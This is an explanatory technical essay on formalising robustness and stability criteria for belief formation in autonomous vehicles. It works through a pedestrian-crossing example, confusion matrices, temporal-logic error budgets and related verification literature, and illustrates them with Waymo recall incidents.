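# Robustness and Stability Criteria for Belief Formation in Autonomous Systems

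## How an autonomous system forms beliefs, and what the two criteria ask of it

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its actions without a supervisor, such as a driverless taxi, a delivery drone, or a warehouse robot. It has no direct access to the world, so its software interprets sensor readings and combines them with knowledge its engineers built in to form an account of the present situation and its possible futures. This account is the system's belief, which here means a data structure, with no implication about minds. The system acts on its belief whether or not it matches the ground truth, meaning the actual state of the world or, during design, the model that stands in for it. Belief formation is the rule that turns the history of observations and the built-in knowledge into the current belief.

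Sensors and classifiers make errors, so an autonomous system will form some false beliefs, and engineers need to know how much error it can tolerate and still do its job. In *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, the computer scientist Astrid Rakow (2023) named two relevant requirements. The system should tolerate a given rate of misclassified objects (robustness), and it should change its plans rarely and, when it must, early enough (stability). She gave each requirement a single sentence and left the rest to future work.

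### A car, a crossing and thirty frames

Rakow opens with a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The car must slow down if people want to cross, regardless of how many there are or the colour of their shirts. (The number matters only if the car might take a detour to save time.) Rakow gives no figures, so the round numbers here are illustrative. The car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h), brakes at 7.5 m/s², can detect pedestrians from 60 m away, and takes 10 camera frames a second.

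The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration:

15² / (2 × 7.5) = 15 m

So the car can cover 45 of its 60 metres before it has to brake. At 15 m/s that takes 3 seconds, or 30 frames. The end of those 3 seconds is the last safe moment, the latest time a change of plan can still prevent the harm. The example ignores the fraction of a second that real brakes need to respond, so the real last safe moment would be slightly earlier. The car travels 1.5 m per frame, and if it brakes one frame too late, it reaches the crossing at about 4.7 m/s, or 17 km/h.

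An encounter is one complete approach to an occupied crossing. Thirty frames is ample for one, but real encounters often allow fewer. In January 2026 a car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, struck a nine-year-old who was crossing midblock in a school zone in Santa Monica, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo said, in a statement included in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026), that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and that the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If that is right, the classifier worked, but the car was too close to the child to stop in time.

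### From sensor to action

Follow one frame through the car. A woman is standing at the kerb, 40 m ahead.

The camera produces an image. Glare, rain or darkness can spoil it, and a van can hide the woman completely, leaving the later stages with only older frames and built-in knowledge. The classifier then finds objects in the image and assigns each a class. It can miss the woman, label her a litter bin, or report a person where there is only a shadow. The tracker links the objects in this frame with those in earlier frames and estimates each one's position and speed. It can lose her between frames, confuse her with the man beside her, place her a metre too far from the road, or assign her a walking speed when she is standing still.

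Control engineers often skip the inner workings of these stages and model only what comes out wrong. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) writes perception as

PEM(W) = W + ε

where PEM stands for "perception error model", W is the environment and ε is whatever sensing and perception add to it. The paper deals with three kinds of ε: random jumps, measurement noise, and a bias that stays within known bounds. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) works with missed detections and measurement noise. This is convenient for proofs about the whole car. It is less convenient for whoever has to repair the car, because ε lumps the stages together.

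The car uses the tracks and its built-in knowledge to form the belief that there is a pedestrian at the kerb who is probably about to cross. Such a belief includes a prediction, so it can be wrong even when every observation behind it is right. In December 2023, two Waymo cars, minutes apart, hit the same pickup truck, which a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. Waymo's explanation to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, was that the software may have wrongly predicted how the towed vehicle would move (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, 2024).

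A system can also lose a belief it has formed. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) recounts an example from the recall filing. In May 2026, a police officer directing traffic by hand stopped a Waymo car at an intersection. Cross-traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer, and the car rolled forward into a collision. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) confirms the outline. The car's belief probably no longer included the order to wait once the officer was out of sight, but a planner that kept the order and gave it too little weight would have caused the same crash.

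The planner takes the belief and selects a manoeuvre, in this example braking for the crossing. It can choose badly even when the belief is good. In April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo car reached an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Motor1 reports that the car drove in at reduced speed. The lower speed suggests that the software had detected a hazard, and that the fault was in choosing to slow down instead of stopping.

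A failure can't always be traced to one stage. Several Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in the spring of 2026, and in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) the company says they wrongly prioritised other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. The first is a planning error and the second a recognition error, and the remedy addressed both.

Finally, the controller turns the plan into brake pressure and steering. A wet road or worn brakes can make the motion differ from the command. The motion changes the scene, the camera takes another frame, and the loop starts again.

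An error at one stage does not necessarily reach the next. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, an upstream error can reach the plan only if it alters something the planner uses, such as whether an obstacle exists, where it is, or what class it belongs to. A planning error can reach the motion only if it changes the commanded motion and no later control or safety override cancels it. In Rakow's example, an engineer might decide that it is tolerable to mistake a giant flower pot for a litter bin, since the car drives past either way.

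Newer designs separate the stages less clearly. In *DriveMind* (2026), a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, maintains several rival beliefs about the traffic scene, each one or two sentences of ordinary English. To update each belief, the model receives the previous version, the car's last action and the new camera image. It returns the updated belief and one of four manoeuvre labels: stop, decelerate, go straight or change lane. In response to a second prompt, the model scores each belief from 1 to 10 for consistency with the image. The belief and the proposed manoeuvre appear in the same few lines of text, but an assessor can still check the belief against the ground truth and, separately, the manoeuvre against what the car should have done.

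### Misses, false alarms and the confusion matrix

A miss is a failure to report something that is there. A false alarm is a report of something that isn't. A confusion matrix sets out both by giving, for each true class, how often the classifier reports each class. Here is one with two classes and invented figures, in which every case is a single frame:

| Ground truth | Reported "pedestrian" | Reported "no pedestrian" | Total frames |
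|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 900 | 100 (misses) | 1,000 |
| No pedestrian | 100 (false alarms) | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The misclassification rate is the share of cases in which the reported class differs from the true one. Here it is 200 frames out of 11,000, or 1.8%. The classifier misses the pedestrian in 10% of the frames that contain one and raises a false alarm in 1% of the frames that don't. The overall rate is low mainly because most frames contain no pedestrian. With enough empty frames added to make 100,000 in total, a classifier that never reports a pedestrian would have a misclassification rate of only 1%.

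So a rate means little unless we know what the cases are and how many fall in each class. It also depends on which classes are used. If the table has only "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", mistaking the flower pot for the litter bin doesn't count as an error.

A perception error in a single frame does not necessarily cause the car to fail. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that replanning can compensate for an error in closed-loop testing, where the car's actions affect what it encounters next. Tests that only run the perception software on recorded data lack this feedback. They produce a confusion matrix, which is not enough to determine whether the car would have stopped.

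### What Rakow proposed

Rakow proposes the two criteria as topics for future work. A notion of robustness "might express" that the system can tolerate a given rate of object misclassification, and a stability criterion might require it to form beliefs such that "replanning is rare and triggered sufficiently early". She does not specify the rate or define "rare" or "sufficiently early".

Rakow's framework needs such criteria because it barely restricts how a system forms beliefs. A system may believe that an object is a house at one instant and a tree at the next. Rakow permits this deliberately, because in a real system several components contribute to the belief and perhaps none of them keeps the result coherent. The system also deliberates afresh at every state, with no commitment to its previous plan. The framework therefore allows a car whose beliefs and plans change at every frame,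 provided it achieves its goals.

Both criteria constrain how the system forms beliefs. The robustness criterion requires the system to reach its goals even when its perception is wrong by up to a stated amount, so a team can meet it by improving the classifier or by making beliefs depend less on any single report. The stability criterion applies to the system's plans, but it constrains beliefs indirectly because the plans are based on them.

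An error rate is more commonly used as an assumption. *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (2025), for example, randomly generates true-or-false beliefs for simulated systems and counts how often they contradict the ground truth. It assumes a lower error rate for systems with better quality attributes. Rakow's criterion instead uses the error rate as a limit, the highest it can go before the system fails.

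An example from Rakow's earlier paper, *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (2022), shows why a sensor's misclassification rate alone doesn't determine whether its errors cause harm ("doxastic" means relating to belief). A car called Ego is trying to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. If the other car is red, it is fast and Ego can turn safely. If it is blue, it is slow and turning causes a collision. Ego's colour sensor swaps red and blue until the cars are less than two tiles apart on the grid they move on, so every colour report is wrong at first, and so is Ego's plan. But Ego has to drive one tile forward before it can turn, and by then the sensor is working, so Ego corrects its belief and its plan in time. The 100% misclassification rate at long range does no harm here because the correction comes before the decision. Rakow also considers a sensor that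 swaps the colours permanently. If Ego acts on that sensor's reports, it turns into the path of the slow car.

### Three things called stability

A belief is stable if it changes only when the world does. If the system classifies an object at the kerb as a pedestrian in one frame, a litter bin in the next and a pedestrian again in the third, its belief is unstable. The software in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had kept reclassifying her. A plan is stable if it persists, as when a car decides to brake for a crossing and keeps braking. Control engineers call the car's motion stable if its speed and position return towards their intended values after a disturbance, or at least stay close to them.

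The belief, the plan or the motion can easily be stable while another of the three is not. The belief can waver between flower pot and litter bin along the whole street without changing the plan. A tiny change in belief, say from 15.1 m to 14.9 m of remaining road, can also switch the plan from one manoeuvre to another. A controller can carry out "brake", "go", "brake" precisely, so that the motion is stable in the engineer's sense even though the plan keeps changing. And a car with a firm plan to stop can still brake unevenly on its way to the line, because noise in the distance estimate feeds straight into the brakes.

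Rakow's criterion concerns the stability of the plan. A stable belief usually helps keep the plan stable, but it can still be false. For example, a system that detects nobody for thirty frames in a row will hold a very stable belief that nobody is there, even if someone is.

### Why neither criterion works alone

Suppose that before the car comes within 60 m of the crossing, it plans to continue at 15 m/s, and that it never replans. Its plan is completely stable, with no frequent or late changes, but the car hits the pedestrians four seconds after they come into range. To exclude this car, the stability criterion has to cover the plan changes that should happen as well as those that do. Which changes should happen depends on the goals and the ground truth.

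If the car instead replans at every frame, using only the latest report, a correct report changes the plan within a tenth of a second, but so does a wrong one. The estimates below use the error rates from the table and assume that errors in different frames are independent, though in practice they tend to cluster. With a pedestrian in view, the plan changes whenever a miss follows a correct report or a correct report follows a miss. The probability of this is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 per frame, or nearly two changes of plan a second. On an empty road, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 frames is 1 − 0.99³⁰, about 26%. The car would therefore brake unnecessarily on roughly a quarter of its approaches to an empty crossing, which could endanger drivers behind it.

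Robustness alone doesn't exclude this car. It may well lurch along but still stop in time at every occupied crossing and reach its destination. If avoiding collisions is the only goal, even a car that parks before the first crossing and stays there is robust, whatever its misclassification rate. But a mission in Rakow's sense has a prioritised list of goals, and the parked car fails if one of them is to arrive within a set time.

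Too much replanning is also a practical danger. A software release in August 2025 changed how Waymo's cars predict the behaviour of other road users. Afterwards, some cars that were correctly stopping or waiting for a school bus with flashing red lights wrongly revised that plan and drove on before the lights went off. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had calculated that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle and should move. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault, and finished updating all 3,067 affected cars on November 17, 2025. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, since most of the known incidents had come after it. Waymo replied that it had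 made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

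## Writing the criteria as formal requirements

The words "rare" and "sufficiently early" are too vague to test a car against. To count errors and changes of plan, an engineer needs exact definitions of the world, the goals, the belief and the plan. Most of these definitions come from Rakow's 2022 paper, and the formal versions of the two criteria below build on them.

### The world and the goals

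Rakow models the application domain as a graph called the design-time world. Each node is a state, labelled with the propositions true in it, such as "Ego is on tile 1". Each arrow leads to a possible next state and is labelled with two simultaneous actions, one by the system and one by its environment. Logicians call this a labelled Kripke structure. An action that is impossible in some state leads to a dead end, which the system has to avoid. During design, the graph serves as the ground truth.

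The goals are formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes infinite sequences of states. LTL adds four operators to "and", "or" and "not":

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| □φ | φ holds now and at every later step | □ no collision |
| ◇φ | φ holds now or at some later step | ◇ past the crossing |
| Xφ | φ holds at the next step | X braking |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that | waiting U crossing clear |

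The system achieves its mission's ranked goals up to priority n if it satisfies goals 1 to n on every path that can result, whatever the environment does.

### Observations, knowledge and beliefs

The system's sensors report some of the propositions. "The other car is blue" and "Ego perceives blue" are separate propositions, so the graph can contain states in which one is true and the other false. An engineer can count these states, which are the misclassifications.

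A belief is a set of alternative realities. Each reality is its own complete graph, with one or more states marked as current. The paths into the marked states are the believed past, and the paths out of them are the believed futures. If the system can't tell whether it is on tile 1 or tile 2, its belief contains a reality for each. A reality need not resemble the design-time world. Rakow requires only that the set of possible beliefs be finite, because the system's memory is finite.

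The knowledge base holds statements that the system takes to be true, though they may be false. Some are rules from its engineers, such as "red cars are fast", and others are messages from trusted sources, such as a traffic control system. Rakow writes Kφ for "the system believes it knows φ". Kφ holds if φ is true in every reality the belief contains.

Belief formation is then a function:

𝓑(h, 𝒦) = B

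Here h is the history of observations so far, 𝒦 is the current knowledge base and B is the resulting belief. Rakow calls the function knowledge-consistent if every belief it produces satisfies 𝒦.

Under this condition, the knowledge base constrains beliefs one at a time, so an engineer can't use it to require stability from one belief to the next. Suppose it contains the rule that a slow car never becomes a fast one or the reverse. Ego can still believe at one step that the other car is fast and always was, and at the next step that it is slow and always was, because each belief obeys the rule. In 2023 Rakow sketched a further logic, LTBLTL, for sequences of beliefs. It can express, for example, that Ego keeps believing the other car is blue until it believes the car is red. She left the study of such properties to future work.

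### The two cars, step by step

The left-turn example shows how the parts work together. Ego starts on tile 1 of its lane, and the other car starts on tile 4 of the opposite lane, heading towards ego. A slow car advances one tile per step. A fast car advances two tiles on its first step and one per step after that. Ego can turn only from tile 2, and turning puts it on tile 2 of the other car's lane. Ego's distance sensor is broken, so it has to infer the other car's speed from its colour, but the colour sensor swaps the colours at long range.

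| | Other car slow (blue) | Other car fast (red) |
|---|---|---|
| Start: positions | Ego 1, other 4 | Ego 1, other 4 |
| Reported colour | Red (wrong) | Blue (wrong) |
| Belief and plan | Fast, so turn at tile 2 | Slow, so go straight on |
| Action | Forward | Forward |
| After one step: positions | Ego 2, other 3 | Ego 2, other 2 |
| Reported colour | Blue | Red |
| Belief and plan | Slow, so go straight on | Fast, so turn |
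| Outcome | The cars pass in separate lanes | Ego turns behind the other car |

If Ego turned in front of the slow car, both would arrive on tile 2 of the same lane. The early error costs nothing because both plans begin with the same action. (One worked example in Rakow's papers describes the right strategy with the fast and slow cases swapped. The formal mappings in the 2022 version are correct and agree with the table.)

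A belief can also leave the system without a rational choice. If Ego thinks it may have started on tile 1 or tile 2, it may need to turn in one case and drive on in the other. Rakow proposes adding sensors or knowledge, or weakening the goals, for instance to "if you are uncertain, choose the safe option".

### Deciding whether a suitable belief formation exists

Rakow proved that once an engineer has fixed the graph, the goals, the observations, the knowledge and the set of possible beliefs, an algorithm can always determine whether any belief formation would make the system succeed. If one would, the algorithm can construct it. To succeed, the system must at each step choose an action that a best strategy within its current belief would also choose. It must also do as well on the goal list as a benchmark strategy. In 2022 the benchmark had the same observations as the system, but in 2023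 it had a full view of the ground truth, so a system can now fail because its sensors are poor.

The idea of the proof is to let a strategy choose beliefs instead of actions:

1. For each possible belief, the algorithm works out how far down the goal list any strategy could get if the belief were true. It then makes each action in turn the only option in the believed current states. If the system can still get equally far, the belief justifies that action.
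2. It copies the design-time world and replaces each of Ego's actions with the beliefs that justify it and satisfy the knowledge base in that state. An action that no such belief justifies leads to the dead end.
3. It computes how far the benchmark strategy can get in the original graph.
4. It searches the new graph for a strategy that uses only the observations and gets equally far. Every move of this strategy is a belief, so the strategy is itself a belief formation.

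The search uses LTL synthesis, whose worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the length of the goals. It still suits Rakow's purpose of early design with small, abstract models. *Cautious Planning with Incremental Symbolic Perception* (2022) constructs driving manoeuvres that account for perception improving over time. It avoids some of the computation by restricting its specifications to an assume-guarantee form (if the environment behaves in this way, the car will do that), for which synthesis takes polynomial time.

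An assessor usually works with a belief formation that already exists. Rakow showed that an algorithm can check one of these too, if a finite set of regular expressions (patterns over the observed history) defines it. An example of such a rule is "Believe in a pedestrian if two of the last three frames reported one." A large neural network has no such list of patterns to check.

There is a loophole in the way the framework scores success, and it affects anything built on it. The score is the worst over all paths. When the other car is slow, no strategy can both turn and avoid a collision, so even a perfectly informed Ego achieves the list only as far as collision avoidance. Now take a belief formation that reports a slow car every time. Ego never turns and never crashes, so it gets exactly as far, and by the letter of the definition it is optimal. The remedy is to make the goal conditional:

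fast → ◇(Ego has turned)

A perfectly informed Ego can achieve every goal on this revised list, but the Ego that never turns can't. At the pedestrian crossing, the corresponding goal is for the car to drive on without stopping if nobody wants to cross.

### Robustness as a budget of errors

The definitions of the two criteria from here on are an original proposal in Rakow's terms.

Let e(i) be 1 if the report at step i differs from the ground truth, and 0 if it doesn't. A path is within budget if no k consecutive steps contain more than m errors:

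e(i) + e(i+1) + … + e(i+k−1) ≤ m, for every i

The system is robust to m errors in k steps, for goals 1 to n, if it achieves those goals on every path within budget. It has to do so whichever of the justified actions it takes. In the crossing example a step is one frame and the report concerns one object, the possible pedestrian. (Engineers also use m-in-k limits for other faults, such as late or lost signals.)

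Ego gets two colour reports before it must decide whether to turn. What it can guarantee depends on which errors the model allows:

| Errors allowed in the two reports | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
| None | No collision, and a turn whenever the other car is fast |
| First always wrong, second always right (Rakow's sensor) | The same |
| Both always wrong | The same, if the belief formation inverts the reports |
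| At most one wrong, and it could be either | No collision, but a turn only if both reports are red |
| Any combination | No collision, and only by never turning |

A sensor that is wrong at most once, at an unknown time, does more harm here than one that is always wrong. Rakow's Ego, which relies on the latest report, is safe only because the error in her model always occurs at the first step. If the environment could move the error to the second report, Ego would steer into the path of the slow car.

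The same reasoning limits how many detection errors can be tolerated at the crossing. Suppose that either a pedestrian waits there for all thirty frames or nobody is there. Fifteen misses in the first case can produce the same history as fifteen false alarms in the second. So if m is 15 or more, no method of forming beliefs can guarantee that the car both stops for the pedestrian and drives on when the crossing is empty. If m is 14, a majority vote over the thirty frames guarantees both.

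A system can tolerate many more bad reports if it knows which ones are bad. In *Church Synthesis Problem for Noisy Input*, Velner and Rabinovich analysed games close to the definition above, in which a controller responds to a stream of inputs and an opponent corrupts some of them. In one version the controller detects every corrupted input, while in the other it doesn't, and the opponent chooses the true values only after the game. At the crossing, the first version would correspond to a camera that flags every unusable frame. One good frame is then enough, so the car can tolerate 29 bad frames out of 30 instead of 14.

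Velner and Rabinovich also considered a limit on the long-run error rate, the share of errors in the first n inputs as n grows without bound. This limit is a poor one for safety, though they thought it the most interesting for practical use. A car that misses a pedestrian in all thirty frames of one encounter, and never errs again, has a long-run error rate of zero. The limit is also harder to analyse. If the controller can't detect errors and the permitted rate lies strictly between 0 and 1, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the controller wins, even for the class of goals that includes everything LTL can express.

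A budget over a fixed window avoids both problems. An engineer can add a record of the last k errors to each state of the graph, and then weaken each goal to "the goal holds, or the errors exceeded the budget". The graph stays finite, so Rakow's algorithms still apply, though the record can multiply the number of states by up to 2ᵏ. However, the car could then satisfy the criterion by driving into low sun where errors are bound to exceed the budget. To prevent this, the model should always leave the environment a way to stay within budget, or treat entering such a stretch as a failure.

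A specification can demand more robustness for some goals than for others. In Hagemeier, De Giacomo and Vardi's *LTLf Synthesis Under Unreliable Input* (2024), the system must achieve a main goal if its unreliable inputs are correct, and a backup goal however wrong they are. For example, a hiker wants to eat every edible berry on a trail but can't be sure which are poisonous. If medicinal herbs grow along the trail, she can eat all the berries, collect the herbs and take them at the end. She achieves the main goal if her senses are right, and finishes the hike healthy even if they aren't. Synthesis with a backup goal has the same worst-case complexity as ordinary synthesis for finite sequences. When Hagemeier and colleagues tested three methods, the one with the worst theoretical bound performed best, so a poor bound alone is not a good reason to reject a method.

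It can also be useful to ask how many errors the system can survive. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (2017) sorts the positions in a game by how many disturbances a player can tolerate from there and still win: up to a fixed number, any finite number, or infinitely many. The best controller tolerates as many disturbances as possible from each position.

### Robustness as a probability

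The second form of the criterion replaces the budget with a confusion matrix. In one encounter, whatever the other road users do,

P(the path satisfies goals 1 to n) ≥ 1 − ε

when the classifier's reports follow the given matrix. Errors now happen by chance, while pedestrians and other drivers remain opponents. (A model that mixes choice and chance in this way is a Markov decision process or a stochastic game.)

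The matrix alone doesn't determine the probability of missing a pedestrian in all thirty frames. If the miss rate is 10% per frame and errors are independent, that probability is 10⁻³⁰. If the classifier instead misses one pedestrian in ten in every frame and always detects the other nine, the matrix is the same but the probability is 1 in 10. The requirement therefore has to state how errors in successive frames depend on each other.

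The requirement also has to specify that ε bounds the probability of failure per encounter. LTL goals cover infinite paths, and a car with the same positive chance of failure at each of infinitely many independent encounters will eventually fail with probability 1, so it could not meet any bound ε below 1 over the whole path.

The two forms are connected because a system that is robust to m errors in k steps succeeds with at least the probability that no more than m errors occur in those steps. If each frame has an independent 10% chance of a miss, the probability of 15 or more misses in 30 frames is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, so the majority vote fails to stop for a waiting pedestrian in about 4 in 100 million encounters. The failure rate would be far higher if errors were clustered.

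### Stability as a limit and a deadline

Let the plan at step i be the manoeuvre the system then intends to carry out, such as "brake for the crossing", and let c(i) be 1 if this differs from the plan at step i−1. The first half of the stability criterion limits the number of changes in any window of w steps:

c(i) + c(i+1) + … + c(i+w−1) ≤ r, for every i

The second half sets a deadline. Suppose keeping to the current plan leads to a step u at which the goals first become unreachable, even for a strategy with a full view of the ground truth. The system must then switch to a plan that achieves the goals at step u − d or earlier.

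In the crossing example, the car can safely start braking no later than step 30, so u is 31. Setting d = 1 allows it to wait until that step. With d = 10, it must start braking by step 21, when it is 28.5 m from the crossing and can stop with a deceleration of 3.9 m/s² instead of the 7.5 m/s² needed at step 30.

Earliness uses up robustness. A car that must decide by step 31 − d has only 31 − d frames to go on, and by the argument about identical histories it can guarantee both goals only if

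m ≤ (30 − d) / 2

For d = 1 this gives 14 errors, and for d = 10 it gives 10. Every two frames of extra margin reduce the number of tolerable errors by one. A team that sets m and d separately may therefore write requirements that no system can meet.

The limit r must also be high enough to allow every change of plan that the ground truth requires. There may be several if a pedestrian can step up to the kerb, walk away and come back within one window. The deadline can apply only if the need for a change arises by step u − d. When a child runs out from behind a parked car, as in Santa Monica, the need may arise after that step.

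### What temporal logic can and cannot express

Plain LTL can express a budget over a fixed window. If e stands for "the report is wrong", then "at most one error in any three steps" is

□(e → (X¬e ∧ XX¬e))

The same approach is impractical for a limit of 14 errors in 30 steps, because the formula would have to rule out each of the 155,117,520 ways of placing 15 errors in a window. A simple program could check the limit by storing the last 30 results. The limit on plan changes has the same form if the graph's labels include the plan.

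The deadline concerns whether the goals are still reachable. That depends on what the system could do, but a single path records only what it did. An engineer can compute the states from which the goals are reachable and label them, so that an LTL formula can refer to the label. Alternating-time temporal logic can express the condition directly because it has operators for what a player can bring about.

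LTL has no way to compare the proportion of errors with a threshold over a stretch of unknown length. Frequency LTL, which *Erratum to "Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic"* (2020) restates, relaxes the "until" operator for this purpose. The formula

correct U^≥0.9 arrived

means that the car arrives at some step and that at least 90% of the reports before then are correct. Such additions are costly. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn, in *"Most of" leads to undecidability* (2020), added constraints as weak as "most past positions satisfy φ" to tiny fragments of LTL. They proved that no algorithm can then decide in general whether a formula is satisfiable, or whether a given system satisfies it. Restricting the use of negation avoids the problem.

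*A Linear Temporal Logic of Frequencies on Finite Series of Events* (Antonelli, Buda and colleagues, 2026) fixes the length of the series in advance, so its logic can express whether a target proportion is still attainable partway through. In one example, an image generator must produce three men and three women in six pictures. If the first three pictures all show men, the target is still attainable, but if each picture has only a 25% chance of showing a woman, the probability of reaching it is 1 in 64. After four men it is impossible. The logic could track an error budget over thirty frames in the same way if the ground truth were available.

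Requirements about probability need yet another logic, such as PCTL, which attaches probabilities to sets of paths. Antonelli and colleagues distinguish these probabilities from the frequency of an event within one path. Rakow's phrase "a given rate of object misclassification" could mean either. A classifier with a 10% chance of error per frame may make no errors in one encounter and thirty in the next.

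### What the finite, adversarial model leaves out

Rakow's model divides time into steps and represents positions as tiles, but a real car's speed varies continuously and its frames can arrive late. A proof about the graph therefore cannot establish how far the real world can depart from the design-time world, or how much variation in timing a belief formation can tolerate. Rakow lists both as open questions.

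Assuming an adversarial environment can be too cautious to be practical. If the model allows a pedestrian to step out from behind any parked van at any moment, then a car passing a van at 15 m/s can't guarantee its goals, because the deadline u has passed before anyone appears. To keep the car moving, the engineer must limit what pedestrians can do in the model, and the guarantee then holds only if real pedestrians stay within those limits. The model also doesn't account for likelihood, so extremely rare paths count as much as common ones.

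Rakow also leaves out beliefs about other agents' beliefs. Her car can't represent "the pedestrian thinks I will stop", although pedestrians often decide whether to cross based on that belief. She argues that safety-critical systems usually rely on conservative approximations and don't need such reasoning. That is reasonable for avoiding a collision, but less so for a goal such as getting past a busy crossing in good time.

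### Minimal change

Belief revision supplies the kind of restriction that Rakow leaves out. It studies how a rational agent should change its beliefs when new information contradicts them. Its best-known theory is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. A guiding principle is minimal change, which means the agent should give up no more of its beliefs than it has to.

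Minimal change limits the size of each belief revision but not how often revisions happen. Standard AGM revision always accepts the new information. If the car believes the crossing is empty and one frame shows a pedestrian, it must believe there is a pedestrian, and it must change back when a later frame shows an empty crossing. The car can therefore brake and release ten times a second even if each revision is as small as logic allows.

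Rakow leaves the principle out because she wants to know whether any belief formation would work and, as she adds in her 2023 paper, because a system that can form beliefs more freely can save more memory and computation. In one of her examples, Ego's beliefs about the other car's colour are always wrong and change abruptly, yet Ego performs as well as if it knew the truth.

Minimal change is also hard to compute for beliefs about the future. *Constructive Preference Relations* (2026) studies contraction, or giving up a belief, for agents whose beliefs are LTL formulas, and has to work around undecidability. It represents an agent's beliefs with Büchi automata, finite machines that accept or reject infinite sequences. Some sets of beliefs cannot be represented this way, and any other finite method would also leave some out.

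### Beliefs about continuous motion

*Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems* (Martins, Platzer and Leite, 2019) addresses the continuous motion that Rakow's graphs leave out. Its logic, d4L, describes physical change with differential equations and keeps the system's beliefs separate from the physical facts, so that a belief can be false. As in Rakow's framework, the system believes a statement if the statement holds in every world the system considers possible. A "learning operator" applies an observation to each of those worlds, and the outcomes become the new set of possible worlds.

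Their worked example is an aeroplane that can climb or descend at 1,000 feet per second and must stay above the ground. Its altimeter reads too high by less than a known amount ε, and the pilot reconsiders after at most T seconds. The pilot may descend only if

B(reading − T − ε > 0)

where B means "the pilot believes" and heights are in thousands of feet. If the pilot considers it possible that the aeroplane is too low, it climbs. Take an ε of 100 feet and a T of one second. The pilot descends only on a reading above 1,100 feet, so the true altitude is above 1,000 feet, and a second later the aeroplane is still in the air. Martins and colleagues prove this for every positive ε and T and for any number of repetitions.

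The bound ε plays the same role as the error budget m. The guarantee covers every error within the bound but does not cover larger errors, however unlikely they are. A safety margin can absorb an altimeter error because the error has a size, but no such margin exists for mistaking a pedestrian for a litter bin. A car that always allowed for this mistake would have to slow down for every litter bin, so the robustness criterion counts errors over time instead.

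The methods also differ in what the engineer must do. Rakow's algorithm searches for a belief formation, but only in a finite model. With d4L, the engineer writes the controller and then proves it safe rule by rule. Martins and colleagues concede that their example is simple enough to prove in an older logic without beliefs, by treating the altimeter reading as an ordinary variable. They expect explicit beliefs to be useful in more complex controllers, such as one in which the pilot descends at full speed if it is sure it is high enough and at half speed if it only considers that possible.

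## Choosing which errors count and how to count them over time

So far, an error has meant any report that differs from the ground truth. That definition is too broad for a real classifier, which makes many mistakes that don't affect the drive. Setting a limit of m errors in k steps requires first deciding which confusions count, at what distance from the crossing, and whether to count frames, objects or encounters.

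### Which confusions change the action

Rakow's flower pot shows how much a count can depend on the choice of classes. Suppose an engineer splits "no pedestrian" in the invented confusion matrix into "other object" and "nothing":

| Ground truth | Reported "pedestrian" | Reported "other object" | Reported "nothing" | Total frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 900 | 60 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Other object | 20 | 780 | 200 | 1,000 |
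| Nothing | 80 | 120 | 8,800 | 9,000 |

The classifier is now wrong in 520 of 11,000 frames, or 4.7%, although it performs as well on pedestrians as before. In 320 of those frames it confused "other object" with "nothing", and the car drives past either way. Excluding these frames brings the error rate back to 1.8%. The 60 and the 40 in the top row both count as misses, because the car fails to brake whether the classifier labels the woman a litter bin or fails to detect her.

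Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, turn this merging into a definition. In their example a car drives towards a stretch of sidewalk that holds a pedestrian, another object or nothing. It must stop just before that stretch if there is a pedestrian, and must not stop otherwise. The probability that the car moves from state s₁ to state s₂ in one step is

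Pr(s₁, s₂) = Σ C(y, x)

where x is the true class, C(y, x) is the share of cases of class x that the classifier reports as y, and the sum runs over every report y that makes the controller take that step. Two reports that lead to the same step go into the same sum, so confusing them changes nothing. (A model checker can then compute the probability that the whole drive meets its requirements.)

Which confusions are harmless depends on the planner and the goals. If the flower pot stands in the lane, or if the planner leaves more room around unknown objects, "other object" and "nothing" lead to different actions. The engineer therefore has to review the list whenever the software changes. According to Waymo's school-bus filing with NHTSA, existing features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles made them drive on past stopped buses only after a new release changed how the cars predicted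 what others would do.

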